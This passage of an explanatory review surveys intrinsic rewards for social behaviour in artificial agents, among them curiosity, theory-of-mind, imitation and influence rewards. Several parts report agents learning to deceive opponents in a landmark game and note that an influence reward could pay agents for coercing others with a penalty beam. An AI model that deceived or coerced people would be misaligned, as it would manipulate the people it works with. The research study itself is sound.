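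These agents had still been selected to avoid recordings. In *Stability of coordination requires mutuality of interaction*, Froese and Di Paolo instead selected agents only for coordinating with a live partner. When they tested these agents against recordings, stable coordination again required a partner that could respond. In 2010, Froese and Di Paolo repeated the perceptual crossing simulation with simpler agents, which also needed a sensory delay to do well.

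The results weaken the inference from the infant studies that babies have an innate mechanism for detecting whether people respond. A baby could behave differently with a recording just because the exchange breaks down. The simulations do not show that babies lack such a mechanism, and they do not explain why babies get upset, since the agents only drift away.

### Why closeness cannot be the drive

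The "oracle" objection applies to making agents sociable by rewarding them for being close to each other, as the simulations might suggest. To calculate F, a program needs the distance to the other agent at every moment, but the agent only feels that it has touched something, which might be the partner, the shadow or the fixed object. A reward based on F would therefore presuppose the ability to pick out the other agent, which Fernando and colleagues want the drive to supply.

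The earlier research asked how agents coordinate, not what might motivate them to, so this is not a flaw in it. Fernando and colleagues also object that the evolved policies are closely fitted to this one task and would not work elsewhere. The same is largely true of the policies in their own study, where two agents learn to deal with each other and, as they acknowledge, would probably not do as well with a stranger. They hope the reward function will carry over instead, though they have so far tried their rewards only in perceptual crossing.

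### The DeepMind version of the task

In the 2025 study, each agent has a position between 0 and 1 on a circle. At each step it can stay where it is or move 0.05 left or right, so moving right from 0.95 brings it back to 0, and a full circuit takes 20 moves. A crossing occurs when the agent comes within a set distance of the other agent, the other agent's shadow or a fixed object. The shadow is 0.2 ahead of its owner, so an agent at 0.9 has a shadow at 0.1. The gap was smaller in the human experiment, at 50 pixels out of 600, or about 0.08 of the circle.

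The agent observes four things at each step:

- its own position
- whether there was a crossing on the previous step
- its last action
- the last reward it received

The agent receives its position as an exact number, which makes the task easier in one respect than it was for blindfolded players, who had to judge their position from the movements of their hand. The agent can recognise the fixed object as the thing that always causes a crossing at, say, 0.4. But nothing in the observation directly distinguishes the partner from the shadow.

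Each agent's policy is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that retains information from earlier steps. The agent needs this memory because a single crossing could have any of the three causes, and only a sequence of crossings and movements can help to tell them apart. Both agents train at the same time, so each has to learn about a partner that is also learning. They train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected but limits how much the policy can change in one update. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the training curves cover about 2,000 episodes.

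Each agent also has a second, smaller LSTM that predicts whether the next step will bring a crossing and gives a confidence for that prediction. It does not choose actions. After every episode, the program adds the agent's observations and the crossings that occurred to a growing dataset and trains the predictor on it. The curiosity reward compares the predictor's output with what happened. The rewards for being understood use the agent's recent history of actions and crossings instead.

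The researchers ran each reward setting five times and reported the average and standard deviation. One later experiment gave a single agent a task reward that depended on where its partner went. Another added a two-step delay between observing and acting.

### What a preference for contact can show

To test whether a reward leads to frequent interaction, Fernando and colleagues compare how often agents cross each other, each other's shadows and the fixed objects. The program that counts the crossings has access to each object's identity, but this does not reintroduce the oracle problem, because the agents neither receive the count nor learn from it.

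Two agents that moved at random would touch all three kinds of object about equally often, so a partner's share of touches well above a third suggests a preference. The preference also has to last. Agents with the curiosity reward did not meet this requirement, because they sought each other out only for a short period early in training. Touching the partner more often than the shadow is probably the easier half of the test, since the human and evolved players managed it just by searching around whatever they touched. Touching the partner more often than the fixed object is more informative about the reward, because an agent can stay near a fixed object indefinitely.

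Fernando and colleagues call this test necessary but not sufficient. Agents selected for closeness could pass it with a goal supplied by the scoring program and no drive to understand or be understood. Two networks could also reach a high count through a routine they happened to learn together, which would fail with any other partner. The researchers propose drawing each pair at random from a larger group, and later letting the trained agents play with people, but leave both for future work.

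Contact also doesn't show whether an agent recognises its partner as another agent. In the human experiment, the fixed object accounted for a third of the contacts but only a ninth of the clicks, because players could touch something repeatedly while knowing that it was not a person. The DeepMind agents have no way to click. If they keep returning to each other, that shows the reward makes the other agent worth returning to, but not whether they have learned to recognise it as an agent or only as a moving source of reward.

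## Rewarding an agent for understanding others

Fernando and colleagues tested the drive to understand as a form of curiosity. Their reward depends on how well an agent predicts its next touch, not on what it touches. They wanted to know whether agents seeking surprise would still seek each other out, since another agent should be harder to predict than a fixed object. Charles Lenay and three colleagues had proposed something similar in 2011 in *You Never Fail to Surprise Me*, a study of the touch task.

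### How the curiosity reward works

If the agent's predictor makes its guess about the next step with certainty p, the agent's reward is

r = 1 − p if the guess was right

r = pⁿ if the guess was wrong

The exponent n controls how steeply the reward for a mistake rises with certainty. Fernando and colleagues give no value for n, so the table uses n = 4 as an illustration. A predictor is calibrated if its certainty matches how often it is right. For example, when it is 90% certain, it is right 90% of the time.

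| Certainty p | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average for a calibrated predictor | Average if wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

At p = 0.9, the reward is 0.10 for a right guess and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, for a wrong one. With a calibrated predictor, the agent would average 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.66, or about 0.16 per step. If the predictor were just as certain but wrong half the time, the average would be 0.38. Because confident wrong guesses bring the large rewards, the agent does best where its predictor is overconfident.

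At low certainty the incentive reverses. With n = 4, a right guess earns more reward than a wrong one whenever p is below about 0.72, so an agent with a poor predictor has an incentive to seek situations where it guesses correctly. Fernando and colleagues compare the later, high-certainty stage to a scientific experiment, in which a researcher finds a situation where a theory makes a strong prediction and then tries to contradict it.

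Training therefore teaches the agent's predictor network to make fewer mistakes and its policy network to find the mistakes that remain. The agent's understanding may well improve, because every surprise becomes part of the predictor's training data. But the agent is rewarded for exposing a gap in that understanding and gets nothing extra for closing it.

### Why the agents did not prefer each other

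Agents with this reward showed no overall preference for each other, although they strongly preferred each other for a brief period around iteration 200 of about 2,000. At first they earned most of their reward by avoiding errors, but they soon earned more by producing errors where the predictor was confident. In sample episodes from the end of training, an agent would touch its partner or a fixed object in a predictable way, move away, and come back to touch it again.

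Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor has limits, and that a policy can always find the places where the predictor begins to fail. With a fixed object, the surprise may come from the agent's own behaviour, since the object never moves and the agent knows its own position exactly. The predictor's inputs include the agent's last action, but apparently not its next one. Suppose an agent is one step away from a fixed object and has stepped onto it the last nine times it was there. The predictor will assign a high probability to a crossing, and the agent can collect a large reward by staying where it is. If this is what happened, giving the predictor the next action would remove much of the surprise, and the partner might become more attractive by comparison.

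In the sample episodes, reward built up faster while agents were in contact with the partner or its shadow, which suggests that moving targets were more rewarding than fixed ones. Yet this did not produce a lasting preference, and Fernando and colleagues do not say why. Part of the reason may be that a fixed object stays where the agent left it, while a partner looking for its own surprises may have moved away.

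The finding is an average over five runs of one reward formula with one small predictor. It does not yet justify the abstract's broader claim that artificial curiosity alone does not lead to a preference for social interaction. Other researchers have defined curiosity differently, and some have obtained social behaviour from it.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces how the definition changed. Early designs rewarded an agent for observations that its predictor got wrong. Later ones rewarded learning progress, which is the rate at which those errors shrink. In simplified form, the two rewards are

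surprise: r = L(now)

learning progress: r = L(before) − L(now)

where L is the prediction error, measured before and after the predictor has learned from recent experience.

Researchers switched from rewarding surprise to rewarding progress because of the white noise problem. Leaves blowing in the wind stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them. Suppose an agent's prediction error stays at 0.02 for a lamp post and at 0.50 for the leaves, but falls from 0.50 to 0.35 for a person. An agent rewarded for surprise would watch the leaves, while one rewarded for progress would get 0.15 from the person and nothing from the other two.

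According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), recent research in cognitive science suggests that people too are motivated more by how quickly uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a similar reward for artificial agents, called Curiosity-Critic, which learns how large an error to expect and rewards only departures from that level.

The DeepMind reward is closer to a reward for surprise than to one for progress. With the illustrative figures above, an event as random as a coin toss would keep giving the agent a reward of about 0.28 per step forever, although the agent could learn nothing from it.

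### A robot that turned to vocal exchange

In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) built a robot whose only reward was learning progress. They tested whether a robot could come to practise communication without a motive specific to communication.

The robot was a Sony AIBO, shaped like a small dog. It sat on a play mat with an elephant ear it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit, and a second AIBO that acted as an adult. The adult copied the young robot's sounds in a lower voice, but only if the young robot was facing it. The young robot had five sensors and seven motor controls, which worked its head, legs, mouth and voice. It began with no information about what any of the sensors or controls did, or about which of the objects was a robot.

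The program sorts the robot's experiences into regions, each a set of similar situations with its own predictor. It starts with a single region and splits a region in two once the robot has enough experience there. Learning progress in a region is

L = (mean error 15 predictions ago) − (mean error now)

where each mean covers 26 successive predictions. If the mean error falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the reward is 0.15. Once the error has levelled off, at whatever height, the reward is zero. At each step the robot usually chooses the action that belongs to the region with the most recent progress, and about a third of the time it acts at random.

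Oudeyer and Kaplan describe four stages in a typical run, which took about half a day. The robot first moved at random. It then practised one kind of action at a time without regard to the target, such as trying to bite the adult or barking at the elephant ear. Next it learned to bite the ear and hit the toy. Finally, it concentrated on making sounds towards the adult and listening to the replies. Vocal exchange came last because it was harder to learn. Biting and hitting produce yes-or-no sensations, whereas a sound has a pitch and a length that can take any value in a range.

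This suggests an alternative to the hypothesis that people evolved a special motive to understand and be understood. Oudeyer and Kaplan argue that a specific motive to communicate would not explain why children keep developing more complex language after their first successes. They also think evolution could more easily have produced a general motive to learn, since the benefits of play and exploration are easier to see.

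The experiment offers limited support for this alternative. Oudeyer and Kaplan say their other runs followed a similar course, but had not yet compiled statistics. They also acknowledge that they designed the surroundings to make communication special, and that the robot's sounds had no effect except to make the adult reply. They call the result a primitive form of vocal interaction, not language.

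It is also unclear how long such an interest would last. Oudeyer and Kaplan use the term "progress niche" for a situation that is neither too easy nor too hard for an agent to learn from, and point out that it disappears as the agent masters it. A robot that could predict every reply would get no reward for continuing to vocalise. Parents can sustain a child's interest by offering new challenges, but a learning-progress reward would give the child no reason to prefer its parents to an equally instructive toy.

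### Curious infants in simulated rooms

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues at Stanford University, 2020) compared several kinds of curiosity in simulated rooms. An observer was placed in the middle of a room with a different kind of behaviour in each quarter. Some of the things it could watch were inanimate and stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others behaved like animals or people by chasing, imitating, reaching for objects or playing peekaboo. They all looked like plain spheres, so the observer could distinguish them only by how they moved. It could turn to look at them but not approach them.

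In eight tests with three random wanderers and one animate behaviour, an observer rewarded for prediction error fixated on the random movement every time. An observer rewarded for disagreement between several predictors did so in seven tests, and one rewarded for novelty did so in four. An observer rewarded for learning progress never fixated on it, but one version of that reward, which compared the predictor with a very recent copy of itself, usually left the observer with no preference because the two were often too similar to show any progress.

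Kim and colleagues solved this by comparing the predictor with a slow-moving average of its past versions. At each update, the program moves the old predictor 0.05% of the way towards the new one:

θ(old) ← 0.9995·θ(old) + 0.0005·θ(new)

With this reward, called γ-Progress, observers spent much more time watching animate behaviour than with the other rewards. Their attention to it often peaked early, then declined as their predictions became accurate. The DeepMind agents' brief preference for each other may have had a similar cause, although their reward was different. In a pilot study, twelve adults also looked more at robots that moved in animate ways than at robots that moved randomly or repetitively.

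Kim and colleagues gave the observer's predictor advance information about which spheres interacted, and their plots of prediction performance show only the best five of ten runs. The study shows that curiosity can direct attention to others, but the spheres followed fixed programs, so it did not test what happens when the observed agents are curious too.

In *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments* (2018), a curiosity-driven program that chose where to look in videos of people settled on their faces and hands. Most of the activity in those videos came from people, so the program had little else active to look at.

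In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) placed a curious agent, a simulated infant with two arms, in a room with a pink ball, a green ball and a caregiver. The caregiver watched the infant until it "pointed", which meant facing something with an arm straight out for five time steps. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver started a game of hide-and-seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled that ball to it. If it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw that ball around the room and chased it.

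The infant had no task. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it started each game, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the infant's reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement between predictors | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, compared with a recent predictor | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
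| Learning progress, compared with an averaged predictor | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity, without a social reward. But their ranking of curiosity rewards is almost the opposite of Kim and colleagues' ranking. Novelty and disagreement did best, while γ-Progress led to fewer games than random movement. One reason may be that this room had no randomly moving distractor, so an agent could pursue whatever was new or uncertain without getting stuck watching one. Another may be that the infant had to hold a particular pose before the caregiver would do anything, so the progress reward was little help until the infant found that pose.

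An infant can also start a game without being interested in the caregiver. The infant rewarded for prediction error mostly chose the rolling game, essentially using the caregiver to get a ball, and then spent its time knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms. Doyle and colleagues recognise this as a case of the white noise problem.

A second experiment used disagreement as the reward and fixed the probability that the caregiver would respond to pointing in a given episode, at values from 1% to 99%. Infants with a more responsive caregiver became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in lively scenes, and only slightly worse in quiet ones. Contact with a responsive partner can therefore improve an agent's understanding, even if the agent seeks that contact for other reasons.

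These studies suggest that curiosity can lead to social contact when the other agent responds reliably and offers more to learn than anything else nearby. Neither condition holds in the touch task, where the partner has no particular reason to respond and causes the same one-bit buzz as a fixed object. The negative result may therefore be due as much to the task as to the reward. Fernando and colleagues could test this by trying a learning-progress reward in the same task.

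Their broader argument still has some force. In both the robot experiment and the simulated nursery, a programmer had made one side responsive. If two agents were merely curious, neither would act as the attentive adult. Each might give up before the other became interesting, unless something also motivated them to respond.

### Rewarding the prediction of beliefs

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reward agents for predicting each other's beliefs, whereas an agent can predict a touch without any idea of what another agent thinks.

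This requires knowing where in a neural network a belief is. Each agent's policy network therefore has a belief layer, in which each output stands for a particular fact, such as whether a door is locked. Training pushes these outputs towards the truth. The agent also needs information that the listed beliefs leave out, so a second channel, called the residual, carries a compressed summary of everything else. The network could send the same facts through the residual and ignore the belief layer. To discourage this, another part of the training reduces the mutual information between the belief layer and the residual. The agent uses both to choose its action.

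A first-order belief is a belief about the world, and a second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. Suppose a door is locked but agent A's belief layer indicates that it is open. Agent B should then have the first-order belief that the door is locked and the second-order belief that A thinks it is open. B's network therefore produces an estimate of every agent's beliefs as well as its own. The reward for yes-or-no beliefs is

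r = r(task) + λ·r(ToM)

r(ToM) = −(1/K) Σ CE(Bᵢ, bᵢ)

Here K is the number of agents, bᵢ is what agent i believes, Bᵢ is the prediction of that belief, and λ sets how much the predictions count. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction gives less probability to the right answer. If A is certain that the door is open and B gives that belief a probability of 0.8, B's penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The penalty would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. For beliefs about quantities, the researchers use squared error.

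Oguntola and colleagues made second-order prediction a reward, rather than training it separately, because they wanted agents to choose situations in which they could tell what others believed, for example by watching or communicating with them. This incentive is almost the reverse of curiosity, since an agent does best with partners whose beliefs it already predicts well. An agent might also earn reward by keeping others ignorant, because the beliefs of an agent that never learns anything new are easy to predict.

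The reward was tested in a game of deception. Two "good" agents and an adversary move around a flat space with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents score well if one of them is near the target and the adversary is far from it. The good agents can sense a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while the adversary has to infer the target from how they move. The beliefs listed for this game are which landmark is the target and how much each good agent's distance counts towards the score.

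| Training | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| No belief layer | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| First-order beliefs for everyone | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| The same, plus the reward for the good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| The same, plus the reward for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Each score is an average over five runs, and higher is better for the side being scored. Whichever side had the reward did better, and its opponent did worse. With the reward, the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which could confuse an observer, and the adversary moved more decisively towards a landmark. Learning to predict beliefs helped agents deceive and see through deception, so there is no reason to expect this reward to make them friendlier.

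Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, with good reason. The good agents gained 0.87 in total, but 0.32 came with the belief layer, before they had any reward for predicting others. The remaining gain of 0.55 is not large compared with the variation between runs. The researchers describe the improvement as significant but report no statistical test. They also chose the best training settings they found for each version, and the version with the extra reward had one more setting, λ, to adjust. All the results come from one simple environment.

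The experiment also does not separate the effect of the drive to understand others from the effect of the ability to do so. Jaques and colleagues' study of influence included agents that learned to predict others but got no reward for influencing them. A similar comparison here would train one group in second-order prediction without rewarding it, and reward it in another group. Every agent also had a task, so the results do not show whether agents would try to understand each other if they had nothing else to gain.

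The reward also fails Fernando and colleagues' condition that an agent can use only its own data, because the training program calculates it by reading the other agents' belief layers directly. After training, the agents no longer need this access and could play with people or with agents of a different design. But they could not keep earning the reward with such partners, because nobody would know the right answers. The designers also have to decide in advance which beliefs matter and supply the true values during training.

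Another limitation is that the reward goes only to the agent that makes the prediction. If B correctly works out what A believes, B earns more and A earns nothing, so B has a reason to make A easier to read but A has no reason to help. Even if both agents have the reward, each gains directly only from the other's transparency. This suits an agent that is trying to hide something, as in the deception game, but it would not be enough to make two agents try to be understood.

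### Later work on modelling other agents

Several later projects on theory of mind give agents better models of each other without rewarding them for understanding. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025), agents keep separate records of their own beliefs and of what others seem to believe, and use both when planning. They infer others' beliefs entirely from behaviour. In the reported tests, these agents avoided collisions and duplicated less work than agents without theory of mind. Agents can therefore estimate beliefs from their own observations, but this does not supply a reward, because an agent that sees only behaviour cannot check whether its estimate was right. It could check whether the estimate correctly predicted the other agent's next action, which might be the nearest substitute.

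Other researchers study goals and intentions. In a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh note that most multi-agent learning systems treat other agents as part of the environment. They propose that agents should infer their teammates' goals so that they can learn behaviour that complements them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that estimates a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, in the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. The network learns from correct labels provided by the game, so, like the belief layer, it depends on a list of mental states that someone has drawn up.

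SAMI, a system that suggests social contacts to students on an online course at Georgia Tech, shows the practical difference between modelling others and wanting to understand them (Kim, Islam and Goel, in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). It has sometimes misread students' introductions, for example by taking a student's birthplace for their current home. In a new design, a student can point out the mistake, and SAMI finds where it went wrong, corrects its record and explains the change. This correction starts with the student's complaint, whereas a system with a drive to understand people would have had its own reason to ask where the student lived.

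The volume's editors ask whether artificial agents can gain the benefits of theory of mind without the emotions, motives and social pressures that produced it in people. They leave the question open, but suggest that AI may not need human-like social intelligence. For many uses, an accurate model of the other party may be enough. A drive to understand others would matter more when no task requires such a model and nobody is there to correct it.

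## Rewarding imitation and mutual influence

To reward agents for being understood, Fernando and colleagues looked for patterns of buzzing that another agent would often produce and an object would not. One of their rewards is for imitation, and a more general one is for any regular connection between what the two agents do.

### Copying and being copied

The imitation reward relies on the difference between moving and keeping still. If an agent is moving when the buzz starts, it may have caused the buzz, but if it is still, something else must have moved. The program records the agent's last ten steps, splits them into the first five and the last five, and compares the moments in each half when the buzz started or stopped.

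An agent can earn reward in two ways:

- *for being copied*, if it moved and produced certain changes in the buzz in the earlier half, then kept still and felt the same changes in the later half
- *for copying*, if it kept still and felt certain changes in the earlier half, then moved and reproduced them in the later half

Suppose A moves onto B and off again, so that the buzz starts and stops. A then waits while B moves onto A and off again. A senses the same two changes and gets the reward for being copied, while B, which waited first and moved second, gets the reward for copying. The size of each reward depends on the number of such matches relative to the number of opportunities for them.

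If two agents were rewarded simply for behaving alike, they could collect the full reward by never moving. The DeepMind reward avoids this problem because motionless agents produce no changes in the buzz. Fernando and colleagues raise the problem when discussing an earlier study of imitation, whose agents avoided it only because they also had a task.

### Matching how well others behave

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to learn something like tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat did very well in tournaments, but it needs a game in which each move is clearly either cooperative or selfish. When agents move around a landscape, cooperating can take a long series of actions, so there is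 no single move to copy.

Eccles and colleagues trained two kinds of agent together. An *innovator* gets only the reward that the game pays. An *imitator* gets the same kind of game reward plus an intrinsic one:

r_int = −(N_im − N_inv)²

N_im and N_inv stand for the recent "niceness" of the imitator and the innovator, or how much their behaviour has helped or harmed others. In the game *Cleanup*, for example, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone cleans waste out of a river, and cleaning earns nothing. One version of N counts how often an agent has cleaned, with each act of cleaning counting 5% less for every step since. If the innovator has a niceness of 6 and the imitator has 2, the imitator's reward is −(2 − 6)², or −16. If both are idle and have a niceness of 0, the imitator gets the highest possible reward from this term, which is 0, but neither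 agent gets any apples.

Another version learns for itself what counts as nice. A network estimates how much each of the innovator's actions changes the reward the imitator can expect in future:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the imitator's expected future reward given the innovator's situation s, and Q is the same expectation once the innovator's action a is known. The researchers tested this version in *Coins*, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour gives the taker 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. The network gave such thefts an average niceness of −0.35 and everything else close to zero.

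Selfish innovators behaved better around imitators. In five-player *Cleanup*, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined in, so there were apples for everyone. In *Harvest*, where apples grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby, selfish groups ate most of their apples early in the game, while groups with imitators spread the harvest out and collected more in total. In *Coins*, imitators also helped, but less than an earlier method that planned ahead using separately trained cooperative and selfish policies.

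The improvement lasted only while the imitators were present. When Eccles and colleagues put copies of a trained innovator together and let them keep learning, the copies soon stopped cleaning. Groups also did no better than selfish agents when imitators were penalised for choosing different actions from the innovator but not rewarded for matching its niceness. The innovator can learn only if others return its good and bad behaviour within the same game.

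To measure influence, the researchers trained a separate network to predict every agent's actions and examined how strongly it linked each agent to the others. The link from innovator to imitator had a strength of 0.97 when a person had defined niceness in advance. When the imitators had to learn what counted as nice, the link was a fairly modest 0.35, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents.

This reward has two shortcomings as a drive to be understood. The imitator needs to know the innovator's states and actions, which breaks the rule that an agent may use only its own data. The reward is also one-sided, because the innovator has no intrinsic reward and values being copied only for the apples it brings. The DeepMind version rewards both agents for the exchange itself.

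### Comparing an action with its alternatives

An imitation reward accepts only one kind of response. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues accepts any response, as long as the other agent would have behaved differently if the first agent had acted differently. For an agent A that might influence an agent B, the reward is

c = D[ p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ]

p(b | s) = Σ p(b | a′, s) · p(a′ | s)

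Here a is what A actually did, b is what B does, and s is everything else that B takes into account, including its memory. The first distribution, p(b | a, s), gives the probabilities of B's possible actions in response to a. To get the second, the program imagines every action a′ that A could have taken, works out how B would have responded to each, and averages the results according to how likely A was to take each one. This average describes how B would behave if it took no notice of what A did. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

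D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log₂(p/q)

In the table of A's and B's movements in the background section, A moved half the time, and B then moved with probability 0.8 if A had moved and 0.2 if it had not. B's average probability of moving was 0.5. When A moves, its influence reward is therefore

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

When A stays still, it earns the same amount. This is also the mutual information between A's and B's actions in that table, and the two quantities agree for a general reason. The mutual information in a given situation is

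I(A;B | s) = Σ p(a, b | s) log₂ [ p(a, b | s) / ( p(a | s) · p(b | s) ) ]

The probability of both actions together, p(a, b | s), equals p(a | s) · p(b | a, s). Substituting this and cancelling gives

I(A;B | s) = Σ p(a | s) · D[ p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ]

The mutual information is the average of the influence reward over everything A might do, so an agent that maximises the reward in the long run will tend to maximise the mutual information too.

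Jaques and colleagues still preferred to reward each action separately, because an agent can then learn more easily which of its actions had an effect. Suppose B reacts exactly as before, but A moves only one time in ten. B's average probability of moving falls to 0.26. A then earns about 0.92 bits when it moves and only 0.01 when it stays still, for an average of about 0.10. The mutual information would give A only the average, while the separate rewards make it clear that moving influences B far more than staying still. They also indicate the direction of influence, which mutual information does not, because only A's action changes in the comparison.

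### What the influence reward did in social dilemmas

Jaques and colleagues first tested their influence reward in a small world where one agent was trapped in a box. Another agent could open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary agent learned never to open the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trials, usually within the first few steps, because the trapped agent's behaviour depended so heavily on that action.

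They then trained groups of five agents in *Cleanup* and *Harvest*. The table shows the total reward each group collected by the end of training.

| Agents | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
| Agents averse to inequality (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, consulting the other agents' policies | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

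All three influence rewards did better than standard agents in both games, but each beat the inequality-averse agents in only one. The version that comes closest to using an agent's own data did best in *Cleanup* and worst of the three in *Harvest*. The scores come from the best training settings the researchers found, with five runs each. The researchers left out *Harvest* runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because an idle agent leaves more apples for the others and makes the group look more cooperative than it is.

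In one *Cleanup* run, an agent with the influence reward learned to walk only when it was going after an apple and to stand still the rest of the time. Other agents could see it from places where they could not see the apples, so they could tell from its movements whether any had grown. Nobody had designed this signal. It gave the agent influence because the information was useful to the others.

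The message experiment supports the same conclusion. Across 100 training configurations, agents whose behaviour depended more on messages tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Listeners heed only messages that help them, so a speaker gains influence by being informative. Jaques and colleagues add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since listeners would learn to ignore a liar over time, but a liar could benefit from a single encounter.

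Influence through actions has no such safeguard. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that deducts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the score of any agent it hits. An agent could presumably change its neighbours' behaviour a great deal by threatening them with the beam, and it would earn influence reward for this just as it would for opening a box. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, and say that whether it leads to cooperation may depend on the environment and the weight of the task reward.

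They also tried giving the reward to the agent being influenced, which anticipates the idea that agents might benefit from wanting to be influenced. This sometimes helped, and the best settings for the basic reward included it in *Cleanup* but not in *Harvest*. They left it out of their other two experiments because it would have prevented the agents from training independently.

### Influence and impressionability

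Fernando and colleagues give each agent an *influence reward* for actions that are informative about what the other agent does next, and an *impressionability reward* for actions that are informed by what the other agent just did. An agent's only information is the buzz, so the program calculates both rewards from the changes the agent felt while keeping still and the changes it produced by moving. The program only counts which events have followed which, without estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

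The calculation works as follows:

1. The program stores the agent's recent actions and buzzes in chunks of four steps, and keeps the latest 20 chunks.
2. For impressionability, it uses chunks in which the agent kept still for two steps and then produced a change in the buzz by moving. For influence, it uses chunks in which the agent produced a change by moving and then kept still for two steps.
3. It counts how often each event in the first half of a chunk goes with each event in the second half, and adds a small extra amount, called a pseudo-count, to every cell of the table.
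4. It calculates the mutual information between the two halves from all 20 chunks, then again from the first 15, and subtracts the second figure from the first.
5. It adds the influence and impressionability rewards together.

Pseudo-counts prevent a few coincidences from looking like a strong pattern. Suppose an agent had only two chunks, one in which a start followed a start and one in which a stop followed a stop. The mutual information would be 1 bit without pseudo-counts, but only 0.08 bits with one pseudo-count in each cell. Fernando and colleagues found that this adjustment can considerably change what the agents learn.

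A simplified example shows why the program subtracts the figure for the first 15 chunks. Suppose that each half of a chunk contains one of two events, the buzz starting or the buzz stopping, and that all 20 chunks qualify for the impressionability reward. The counts for all 20 are:

| | Agent then made the buzz start | Agent then made the buzz stop |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the buzz start | 8 | 2 |
| Felt the buzz stop | 2 | 8 |

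Adding one pseudo-count per cell makes these 9, 3, 3 and 9, which gives mutual information of about 0.19 bits. If the counts for the first 15 chunks were 5, 2, 2 and 6, they become 6, 3, 3 and 7, which gives about 0.10 bits. The reward is 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 bits. The last five chunks all fitted the pattern, so the agent is rewarded for becoming more responsive.

The next table keeps the same 20 chunks but changes how the matches were spread over time.

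| Recent behaviour | Counts in the first 15 chunks | Information in the first 15 | Information in all 20 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became more regular | 5, 2, 2, 6 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Stayed about the same | 6, 2, 1, 6 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Became less regular | 8, 0, 0, 7 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.32 |

Once a steady pattern fills the buffer, the reward is close to zero, and if the pattern breaks down, the reward turns negative. In this respect it resembles a reward for learning progress. Two agents with a settled routine would have to vary it, or let it lapse and build it up again, to get much more reward.

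The steady pattern still earns 0.02 bits because pseudo-counts reduce the estimate from 15 chunks slightly more than the estimate from 20. Without them, a pattern that kept exactly the same proportions would earn nothing. This leftover reward grows as the pattern becomes more regular. With one pseudo-count per cell, a routine with no mismatches would keep earning about 0.07 bits, nearly as much as the improving pattern in the example. Fernando and colleagues do not give the size of their pseudo-counts, so it is hard to tell how much reward their agents could keep getting from a perfect routine.

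### Contact between the agents

The agents touched each other far more often than they touched shadows or fixed objects, both under the imitation rewards and under the combined reward for influence and impressionability. The imitating agents settled into repetitive sequences of touching and separating. Agents with the combined reward, which is more general, also touched and separated repeatedly, but in more varied ways.

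With the combined reward, the number of crossings between the agents fell later in training, while both agents' rewards continued to rise. Fernando and colleagues explain that the agents gain from systematic exchanges, not from contact itself. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the reward only measures closeness.

The agents' preference for the partner over a fixed object gives little evidence about whether they distinguish a partner from other things that move. A fixed object can never start or stop the buzz while an agent is keeping still, so under these rules it can never bring the agent a reward. The researchers could therefore expect the agents to lose interest in fixed objects. The agents did learn to coordinate, which still matters because they could have failed to find any rewarding pattern.

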